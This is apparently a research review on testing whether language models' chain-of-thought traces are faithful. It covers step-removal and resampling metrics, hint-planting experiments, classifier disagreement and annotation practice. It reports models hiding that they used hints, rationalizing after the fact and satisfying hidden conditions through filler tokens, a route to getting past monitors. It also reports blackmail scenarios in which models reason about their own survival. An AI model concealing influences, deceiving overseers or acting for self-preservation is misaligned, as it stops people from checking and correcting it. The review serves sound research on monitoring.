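Here *U* is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. *N* is the share on which the model, answering without a trace, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled.

Accuracy had a strong linear relationship with the normalized score (R² = 0.74) but almost none with the raw score (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues rejected the idea that a model's reasoning becomes less faithful just because the model is right more often, and cautioned against using the rate of changed answers to assess faithfulness.

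Some of this correlation comes from the formula itself. On questions with four options, a model that always picks A has *U* = 1 and *N* = 1, so it scores 1. A model that guesses at random has *U* = 0.25 and *N* = 0.25, so it also scores 1. A model that is always right has *U* = 1 but *N* = 0.25, because shuffling leaves the correct option under the same letter only a quarter of the time. It scores 4, the worst possible score here, whatever its traces contain.

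Bentham and colleagues suggest another reason why capable models might look unfaithful. The information that a trace spells out may already be stored in such a model's parameters, and the model may use it even when nobody asks for the steps. The model that redid the carry in 17 + 28 without writing it out is a small example.

### The step-removal score

A common variant deletes one step at a time and measures the effect on the model's confidence. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, give the version that comes with Shen and colleagues' benchmark. For a trace with *T* steps and an original answer *a*:

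score = (1/*T*) × Σ |P(*a* | full trace) − P(*a* | trace without step *i*)|

The sum runs over all the steps, and P is the probability the model assigns to *a*. A high score means the answer depends on the individual steps, and the metric treats this as a sign of faithfulness.

Suppose two models answer the same multiple-choice question about interest rates. Each writes a three-step trace and assigns its answer a probability of 0.95. The first model can solve such problems, and its trace describes how it solved this one. The second model, which can't solve them, guessed option B and then wrote three steps leading to B. The numbers in this example are invented.

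| | Full trace | Without step 1 | Without step 2 | Without step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real solver | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.027 |
| Rationalization | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The solver's confidence changes by only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05, an average of 0.027, because it can work out any missing line again. The guesser's confidence changes by 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60, an average of 0.45. Once the derivation has a gap, it no longer leads to B, and the guesser has no other way to reach that answer. On this metric, the invented derivation scores about 17 times as high as the accurate trace.

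The same reversal can occur in real traces. Angdembay and colleagues found that this score tends to be higher for traces that human annotators labelled unfaithful.

The absolute value also discards the direction of the effect, so a step whose removal makes the model more confident counts as much as one whose removal makes it less confident. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) keeps the sign in a related score based on corrupted steps, which is negative when the corruption raises confidence in the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this score was about 97 on grade-school maths problems but only 0.6 on Dyck-n, a bracket-matching task, where the margin of error included zero.

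Angdembay and colleagues also describe prefix instability, a score that doesn't require deleting steps from the middle of the trace. It takes the model's probabilities for every possible answer after each step and averages the total change from one step to the next. A model that solves the problem at the outset has stable probabilities throughout, so it gets a low score even if its steps are accurate.

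### How dependence and accuracy come apart

Silent recomputation explains the solver's low score. It also explains the results of a 2023 experiment by Gao, described in the LessWrong post *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*. Some GPT models reached the right answer to arithmetic problems even after Gao changed a number in an intermediate step by up to 3. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) proposes a simple control, which is to ask the question first with no trace. If accuracy is about as high as with the full trace, the model's resistance to edits can't show whether it used the trace. Most tests that delete or corrupt steps would fail this control on a sum like 17 + 28.

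When steps are redundant, deleting them one at a time can make them look unimportant even if the model relies on the text. In the trace for 17 + 28, the first line ends with "carry 1" and the second mentions "the carried 1". Deleting either mention leaves the other in place, so the answer may stay the same, while deleting both could change it.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* took steps that an earlier test had marked as unnecessary and replaced them with text of the same length from other problems. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, a change well within chance. Corrupting a neighbouring step on the same problems lowered accuracy by only about two points. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles in which each step depends closely on earlier ones, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points. A small drop doesn't show whether the model recomputed the missing content, found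 it elsewhere in the trace or had never used it.

The edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls such edits off-policy. The researchers studied scenarios in which models often blackmail someone, and inserted sentences into the reasoning that might deter the blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. All three kinds had little effect on how often the model blackmailed. They often read oddly in context, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. When the researchers instead sampled sentences with the same meaning from the model at that point in the trace, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely. An experimenter who tried only handwritten edits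 would have underestimated how much the reasoning mattered.

Unfamiliar text can also produce the opposite error. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler made of animal or fruit names cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to nearly zero. The model had stopped using the short answer format and started producing long outputs. If researchers treat a changed answer as a sign that the model depends on its reasoning, they will mistake this kind of disruption for dependence.

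Finally, a model may copy an answer stated in the text without using the reasoning that precedes it. Garcia tested this with worked solutions to grade-school maths problems, each ending in a line such as "The answer is 24." Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the late steps had come from that line.

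Garcia then gave models a correct derivation followed by a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the answer from that line in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate fell to 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the problem may be small in the largest models. Most of the derivations were reference solutions from the datasets, not the models' own reasoning. When models wrote their own reasoning, Garcia found that they had settled on the answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. A model can use its steps while writing them and still copy the last line when given a finished text.

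The model in the earlier example likewise copied 45 from the end of its invented derivation, so almost any test of dependence would give that trace a high score. Macar and colleagues found something similar in real traces. They gave a reasoning model questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted the opening sentences of each trace under the same question with no hint. The more of the trace they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, so the text affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

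### Resampling in place of editing

Resampling avoids unnatural edits because the model writes the replacement text itself. One version, Du and colleagues' advantage score, compares completions before and after a step. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduces another version for long traces and compares it with early answering.

They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, with an average length of 144 sentences. In the early-answering version, they stopped the model before and after a sentence, forced it to answer at once, and repeated this 100 times. In the resampling version, they let it finish reasoning normally 100 times from each point. They kept only the runs in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original,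 since a model that writes the same thought again provides no evidence about its absence. The importance of a sentence *S* is then

importance(*S*) = D_KL[ p(answer | *S* replaced) ‖ p(answer | *S* kept) ]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they are identical.

In the same traces, calculations had the largest effect under early answering, while the most important sentences under resampling were those in which the model chose a plan, expressed uncertainty or backtracked. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a necessary calculation may follow almost automatically from an earlier plan, so the model redoes it after a deletion. Early answering doesn't let the model redo the calculation. It also undervalues the plan, which has little effect until the model carries it out.

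A model may also drop an idea and return to it twenty sentences later. *Thought Branches* therefore adds a measure called resilience, the number of times the experimenters must resample before the idea stays out of the trace. They then compare answers using only the runs in which the idea never returns.

Macar and colleagues applied resampling to the blackmail scenarios with four reasoning models. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence made almost no difference to the decision. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. The researchers take this as evidence that the talk of survival was mostly post-hoc rationalization. The experiment shows that the self-preservation sentences had little influence, but it can't rule out that a motive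 affected the decision without appearing in the text.

The method requires a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences would need more than 14,000 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. That is practical for a close study of a few traces but not for routine checks on a deployed model.

### An audit of eleven models

*Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI* (Saffarini, 2026) returned to the simpler approach of planting errors and used it to test eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model solved 30 problems. Saffarini then altered each trace in four ways, by inserting an arithmetic error, reversing a piece of logic, swapping a fact or deleting a step, which gave 1,320 trials. In each trial, the model had to give the answer that followed from the corrupted reasoning and,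 separately, the answer it would reach from scratch.

Overall, the audit counted 56.1% of trials as faithful. The newest large models scored 67% to 69%, older ones 50% to 59%, and the smallest 35% to 42%. Lanham and colleagues reported the opposite trend, with larger models looking less faithful. Unlike their experiment, the audit requires a model to work out what follows from a flawed argument and keep that separate from its own answer, which stronger models are probably better at. Some of the rise in scores may therefore reflect better instruction-following rather than more faithful traces.

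The companion paper *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* uses the same trials to define a failure. A trace is decorative if the model's own answer stays the same after someone plants an error in the trace, even though the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning on request. About a fifth of trials met this definition. But the adder from the earlier example, which redoes any faulty line, would also meet it, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the original steps produced the original answer.

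Saffarini also asked the models whether a corrupted trace contained an error, and they said it did in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without one. If the models rarely noticed the errors, deliberate correction is a less likely reason for the unchanged answers, but they could still have solved the problem afresh without checking the faulty step. When the trace was laid out in a "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, apparent detection rose above 95%, which Saffarini attributes to simple text matching. Because detection varied so much with the trace's format, it is hard to know how well these rates measure the models' ability to notice errors in their own reasoning.

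### Why dependence is still worth measuring

Defenders of these tests can accept most of the criticism and still find the results useful. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful, but they claimed that a trace has fewer ways to mislead when the answer depends on it. Brauner and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that when a task requires a trace, models struggle to evade a monitor without significant help.

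Dependence also matters to anyone who wants to change what a model does. A safety team that plans to interrupt a trace or insert a warning into it needs to know whether the model will respond. The blackmail experiments test this directly, and their results are useful even if the trace describes the model's motives poorly. A dependence score is much easier to interpret alongside the three checks Garcia recommends: the model's accuracy with no trace, where the text states the answer, and the results of edits at every position.

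A model whose answer depends strongly on its reasoning trace can still be doing other computation. Baherwani and colleagues found in one experiment that filler tokens let Claude Opus 4.5 make its output satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on the main task. They tested this only on artificial problems and don't claim that it would defeat a monitor in practice. But a test that tracks only the main answer would not have detected that the model was also satisfying the hidden condition.

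## Experiments that plant a hint in the question

An experimenter can also change the question instead of the trace. In the 17 + 28 example, the model took 45 from a note in the prompt and wrote a derivation that didn't mention the note. A hint test sets up this situation on purpose. The experimenter asks a question with and without a hint, keeps the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option, and counts how many of those traces mention the hint.

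Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before today's reasoning models existed. They added features to the prompt that pushed models towards a particular answer. The models rarely mentioned these features in their explanations, even when the features had changed their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

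### The hints and the mention rates

Anthropic compares the hints in its Alignment Science team's 2025 study to a note slipped to a student before an exam. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong. The milder ones said that a Stanford professor favoured an option, or put the answer in fake metadata. A more troubling one said that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave the answer, and left the model to decide whether to use it.

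Averaged over all hint types, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 in 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorized access, Claude's rate was higher than R1's, at 41% compared with 19%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

The researchers then trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its trace would also disclose more in it. The mention rate rose at first, by a relative 63% on one question set and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

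A mention rate should account for answer changes that the hint didn't cause, because omitting a hint that had no effect shouldn't count as unfaithful. Such changes happen because models' output is partly random and can be affected by small differences in the prompt. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, estimate that such changes occur about 1% to 5% of the time, while their hints changed the reasoning models' answers about 10% to 30% of the time.

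The size of the problem is easy to work out. Let *m* be the share of answers that move to the hinted option when the hint is present, and *r* the share that would have moved there anyway. Only a fraction 1 − *r*/*m* of the selected cases then reflect the hint. If the traces in the other cases never mention it, the mention rate among the real cases is

corrected rate = raw rate / (1 − *r*/*m*)

Suppose the raw rate is 36% and *r* is 2%. The corrected rate is then 40% for a strong hint that changes 20% of answers, and 60% for a weak hint that changes only 5%. Low mention rates therefore need the most caution when the hint is weak.

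### What is known and what is inferred

Because the experimenter controls the hint, comparing answers with and without it shows that the hint influenced them, except where they changed by chance. This part of the label is based on knowledge of how the answer arose. To call the trace unfaithful, someone must also judge whether it mentions the hint and, if it doesn't, infer that it misdescribes the reasoning.

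Some traces give strong evidence that the model used the hint. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), the metadata around a probability question contained the wrong answer 0.24609375. One model wrote out the correct product, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but gave its value as 0.24609375 instead of 0.234375. An arithmetic slip would be very unlikely to match the hint to eight decimal places, so the model almost certainly took the number from the metadata. Another model worked out the correct value first and then wrote that the metadata suggested a different answer.

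In other cases the hint may affect the answer by changing the reasoning. Suppose a professor's opinion makes a model doubt its first result. The model rechecks, makes a real mistake, and arrives at the professor's answer. Its trace omits the source of the doubt, but every step it describes took place. Omitting the hint therefore doesn't settle whether a trace is faithful, and neither does mentioning it, as in the example of the note with the invented check.

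Li and colleagues looked inside a model for the mechanism by which hints from an authority changed its answers. Seven kinds of analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism, but this doesn't show that none exists or that the reasoning traces are unfaithful. A monitor in the same study separated changed answers from unchanged ones, but so did a rule that used only the final answer, so the traces may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success.

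Experiments with simple hints also provide little evidence about tasks for which the model needs its chain of thought. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini models received metadata containing either a plain wrong answer or a rule from which they had to compute one. The models often followed the plain hints and frequently concealed them. They followed the rules barely more often than chance, and often mentioned the rule when they did. Anthropic acknowledges that its own questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought.

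Researchers also reuse hint-induced traces as labelled examples for testing detectors, and those labels combine the same known influence with the same inference.

### Three classifiers, three rates

Deciding whether a trace mentions a hint turns out to be harder than it sounds. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with five types of misleading hint. In 10,276 of the 29,880 runs, the answer moved to the hinted option. Young then applied three classifiers to all of these traces:

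- A set of 38 text patterns searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". It counted 74.4% of the traces as faithful.
- A pipeline used the same patterns first and sent the traces they missed to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority. It counted 82.6% as faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, decided whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer. It counted 69.7% as faithful.

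The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet depended heavily on the type of hint.

| Hint type | What the prompt adds | Pipeline: faithful | Sonnet: faithful | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | An expert's or user's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | An earlier answer attributed to the model | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | Tags that contain the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
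| Grader | Information about what the grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unethical | An answer obtained improperly | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

For sycophancy hints, the pipeline classified 883 traces as faithful that Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened for only 2. Typically, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, gives an analysis of the problem, and concludes that it also arrives at B. The pipeline accepts this mention as sufficient, but Sonnet rejects the trace because the professor's opinion is presented as incidental.

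Young considers both readings defensible. But in these cases the model chose a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful. Sonnet's stricter standard seems better here for judging whether the trace describes the reasoning accurately. It isn't reliably better, though. In one metadata case, Sonnet generously accepted the phrase "expected format" as an implicit reference to the hint. The classifiers disagree partly because they use different definitions and partly because they make mistakes, and Young had no human labels to show how often either was wrong.

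The models' ranking also depends on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth with the pipeline (71.9%) to third with Sonnet (81.0%). The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90), and Seed-1.6-Flash came last in both. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet. Chen and colleagues reported 39%, but they used different prompts and a different version of the model, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the classifier.

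Rates also depend on which text the classifier reads, since a reasoning model writes a shorter explanation for the user after its trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, the text for the user did not acknowledge the hint in 55.4% of the cases where the trace did. The hint was mentioned only in the text for the user in 0.5% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers 41,832 runs from 12 models, recommends treating published rates as estimates that depend on the classifier.

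### Can a trace be faithful without naming the hint?

Even a perfect classifier could not settle whether a trace that omits the hint is unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that inferring unfaithfulness from omission is often wrong. A model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, and a trace has to compress it into a sequence of words, so a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

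One study tested three small models on everyday science and general-knowledge questions, then repeated parts of the work on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen-3-32B. The hints were a professor's opinion, metadata, and black squares that marked the suggested option. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the small models' hint-following traces were unfaithful, rising to nearly all of them when the hint was metadata or black squares.

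Many of these traces passed other tests. When the experimenters replaced the trace with "...", the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in about 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares on one question set. At least half of that model's eligible traces counted as faithful under a test that makes a model unlearn individual steps. But these tests measure whether the answer depends on the trace. The invented derivation of 45 could pass them too, so passing doesn't show that a trace that omits the hint is faithful.

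Their next argument concerns repeated sampling. If a trace leaves out the hint only because it is a compressed account, another attempt might include it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* hint-following traces mentions the hint. For *n* such traces, of which *c* mention it, the score is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

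where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. With the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, more samples made little difference in most settings.

A score of this kind can be high even when the model very rarely mentions the hint. If 2 of 40 traces mention it, faithful@1 is 0.05, but faithful@16 is 0.65. A user normally sees one trace, and 95% of the time it would omit the hint. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the concern that the score selects favourable runs. They answer that random mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint, whereas the real curves differ sharply. That answer isn't convincing, because a hint that the model almost never mentions produces a flat curve whatever the explanation. And if rising curves indicate that the explanations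 are merely incomplete, the flat curves for metadata and black squares indicate real unfaithfulness.

The strongest part of their case uses causal mediation analysis, which divides the hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the trace. Let *x* be the plain question and *c* the trace written for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with the hint and the resulting trace. With *p* as the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over questions:

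direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 0.10 when the model gets the plain question and the trace it wrote for that question. Adding the hint while keeping that trace raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Pasting the hint-induced trace under the plain question instead raises it to 0.60, so the indirect effect is 0.50. The actual analysis included only traces that didn't mention the hint. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for every small model and question set. The direct effect was generally the larger of the two with metadata hints, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares.

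Like Macar and colleagues' experiment with pasted traces, this result shows that such traces can influence the answer instead of only justifying a decision already made. It doesn't show that the traces are accurate. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the hinted trace reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. A strained argument like this can lead a model to the hinted answer while concealing why the model adopted it.

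Much of the dispute is therefore about where the process that a trace should describe begins. A trace that the model follows to its answer can be faithful if the process begins with the written steps, but if it begins with the question, the trace has left out the hint that changed the answer. The second standard is the relevant one for a reader who wants to know why the model chose its answer. Anthropic's data are also evidence against lack of space as a general explanation for the omissions, since the traces that omitted hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them.

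Zaman and Srivastava's own judge was weak. On 100 traces they labelled by hand, it was right 80% of the time but found only 31% of the real mentions of the hint. Those figures imply about 16 real mentions, so a judge that always answered "no mention" would have been right about 84% of the time. They repeated the "..." and unlearning tests on traces that contained no hint words, and the overall pattern held. None of these objections undermines the main claim of the version published at ACL in July 2026, which is only that missing hint words alone don't prove unfaithfulness.

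### Do mentions track influence?

Hint tests discard the cases where the answer stays the same, so a model that mentions every hint, whether or not it affected the answer, gets a perfect score. An informative explanation should mention influential factors more often than irrelevant ones.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) criticizes an older counterfactual test by Atanasova and colleagues. That test inserts a word into the input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the explanation contains the word. A model could pass every time by repeating its whole input in its explanation. The test also counts a shift in probability from 49% to 51% as an effect, because the top answer changes, but ignores a shift from 1% to 49%.

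Their correlational counterfactual test measures the size of the shift with the total variation distance between the predictions before and after the insertion, *P* and *Q*:

TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*. The score is the correlation, across many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage implied that the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" produced a distance of 0.7, and the new explanation said the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. Such a case raises the score only if explanations usually leave out words that have little effect.

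The two tests can rank explanations differently. Siegel and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write its reasoning before its answer. By the older test, 28.8% of its explanations were unfaithful on the commonsense set ECQA and 37.2% on e-SNLI, the set with the horses. The newer test ranked the two sets in the opposite order, with correlations of 0.038 for ECQA and 0.304 for e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned nearly everything, important or not. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) later proposed a simpler version of the newer test that records only whether the answer changed, and found that it accounts for most of the variation in the original score.

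Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, edited whole concepts rather than random adjectives, which are a poor substitute for the factors people care about. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

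Matton and colleagues generalise this comparison. A helper model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed. The concept's causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer distributions for the rewritten and original questions. Its explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present it as influential. The question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these two effects across its concepts. Matton and colleagues estimate the score with a statistical model that pools information across questions.

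On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The ranking is uncertain because the 90% intervals were wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5, for example). All three scored lower on 30 medical questions, between 0.30 and 0.50.

The results for individual concepts are more informative than the totals. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that they could not tell, and the GPT models cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the experimenters removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. The information about wealth had contributed to their refusals, but their explanations did not mention it. Despite this serious omission, GPT-3.5 had a high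 correlation of 0.72 on this question, because it did cite the most influential concept.

In a medical case, a patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor reading those explanations would be misled about which findings mattered. The method depends on the helper model changing one concept at a time, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

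### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

All of these experiments insert or alter something to create a known influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) instead looked for unfaithful traces on ordinary questions. They asked 15 models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and collected ten responses to each. Exactly one question in each pair should get a yes.

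Gemini 2.5 Flash answered two questions about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, 200 times each. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no 198 times. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no 126 times, and one trace included the argument that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. Each argument might seem reasonable on its own, but their standards for comparing locations are different.

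Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5% on that type of question, and the question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49%, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs.

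Researchers can observe the contradiction here, but they have to infer its cause. Reversing a question might lead the model to recall different facts and report them honestly. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this as a plausible alternative. In a median of 52% of unfaithful pairs per model, the facts were inconsistent but the model didn't switch arguments. In a median of 18%, the model switched arguments while keeping the facts the same, which recalling different facts can't explain. They also found signs of the models' leaning toward yes or no in their internal states before the reasoning began.

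The results also depend on filtering. Removing ambiguous questions lowered the range of failure rates from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions to 0.04–13.5%. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, so differences between the models with the lowest failure rates may not be meaningful.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% isn't directly comparable with its result on the hint test, in which it left out the hint 75% of the time, because the two figures have different denominators. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the many on which the model may have had no bias to conceal. A low rate on ordinary questions suggests that the problem is rare there, but it doesn't show that the model would disclose an influence when there is one.

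Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem asked for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" and ruled out every *n* above 1. The answer was correct, but the trace contains no such examination. To find shortcuts like this, the researchers had a language model answer eight yes-or-no questions about each step, then reviewed the flagged responses by hand. The labels depend on how well the model and the researchers judged the text, because there was no planted hint or contradictory answer to check them against.

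## Judgements by human and AI readers

Most people who read a trace have only its text, with no planted hint or reversed question to check it against. Researchers often use readers' verdicts on the text as the standard for faithfulness. FaithCoT-Bench (Shen et al., ICLR 2026) relies on such verdicts.

### How FaithCoT-Bench got its labels

Shen and colleagues took 378 questions from four domains. They drew 100 each from LogiQA (logic), AQuA (algebra) and TruthfulQA (facts that people often get wrong), and 78 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Two small open models, LLaMA3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered them with a chain of thought. The published example traces are short, with six to eight numbered steps.

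Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled the traces in three rounds. In the first, they worked separately, recording whether each trace was faithful, how confident they were and, if it was unfaithful, the reason and the steps responsible. In the second, they discussed the cases where they disagreed or had low confidence, and tried to persuade each other. They also drew up a list of eight signs of unfaithfulness from recurring patterns. In the third, they checked each other's labels against the list and discarded any case they still couldn't settle.

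Their instructions were to read the question, the trace and the final answer, and to judge whether the trace reflected the model's internal reasoning. They could answer "faithful", "unfaithful" or "uncertain". The instructions mention no other evidence, such as how the model answers when the prompt changes.

The eight signs fall under two causes. Post-hoc reasoning, also called post-hoc rationalization, accounted for 42% of the unfaithful traces. Spurious reasoning chains, whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer, accounted for 58%.

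| Cause | Sign | What the annotator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | Selective explanation | Much more detail on the chosen option than on the others |
| Post-hoc reasoning | Thin analysis of rejected options | Incomplete or perfunctory reasons for rejecting them |
| Post-hoc reasoning | Revised conclusions | Earlier steps changed or contradicted to fit the answer |
| Post-hoc reasoning | Unsupported confidence | A confident answer with little evidence for it |
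| Spurious chain | Step skipping | A jump to the conclusion without the steps in between |
| Spurious chain | Unjustified reversal | A claim overturned without a reason |
| Spurious chain | Weak or irrelevant justification | Steps with little bearing on the options |
| Spurious chain | Invalid chain | Mostly incoherent or irrelevant steps |

Step skipping was the most common sign, at 24%, followed by selective explanation at 20%. All eight signs are properties of the text. Shen and colleagues describe such signs as "practical substitutes for the inaccessible ground-truth reasoning path".

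### What the agreement figure means

The kappa of 81.0 to 97.2 (out of 100) measures the annotators' agreement after these three rounds, not the agreement between their independent judgements. Four models answering 378 questions would produce 1,512 traces, but the published counts cover 1,183. The missing 329 include any traces that the annotators gave up on and any that were invalid for other reasons.

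Even a kappa reached without discussion would show only that two readers apply the same standard. Suppose that 20 of 100 traces are unfaithful, 20 skip a step, and 5 are in both groups. Two annotators who treat every skipped step as unfaithful will flag the same 20 traces, so their kappa is 1. But their labels match the truth on only 70 traces, and random labels with the same totals would match on 68 on average. The kappa between their labels and the truth is therefore about 0.06.

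### Errors in both directions

The invented derivation of 45 shows none of the eight signs, so an annotator who followed the instructions carefully would call it faithful.

An accurate chain of thought can also fail a reader's check for faithfulness. Suppose a model answers an algebra problem by recognising it, and writes only the problem and the answer. The trace leaves nothing out, because there were no intermediate steps, but it fits the description of step skipping. If a model found option B convincing at once and barely considered the others, an accurate explanation would be one-sided. If a model changed its mind for no good reason and said so, its trace would show an unjustified reversal.

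The annotators' instructions allow a faithful trace to contain factual or logical errors. But they also list gaps, contradictions and missing steps as examples of unfaithfulness, even though a model's real reasoning may contain all of these.

Some of the published labels are hard to defend even as readings of the text. One question asked what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that "coma" never stood for anything, and chose the correct option. The annotators marked this as unfaithful, saying that it overturned earlier reasoning without an explanation, but it is difficult to find anything in the trace that it overturned.

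In another question, the model had to identify a Jewish American called Bernie who became famous in the mid-1980s for a controversial act. It correctly chose Goetz, who shot four people on a New York subway train in 1984, but its trace describes a 1987 subway incident in which a woman bit a man. The model may have recognised the name and made up a story to support it, or it may have relied on a garbled memory and reported it accurately. The text is not enough to determine which happened. The trace was labelled "unfaithful" on the grounds that it gave no reason for the final choice, although it does cite the date and the controversy.

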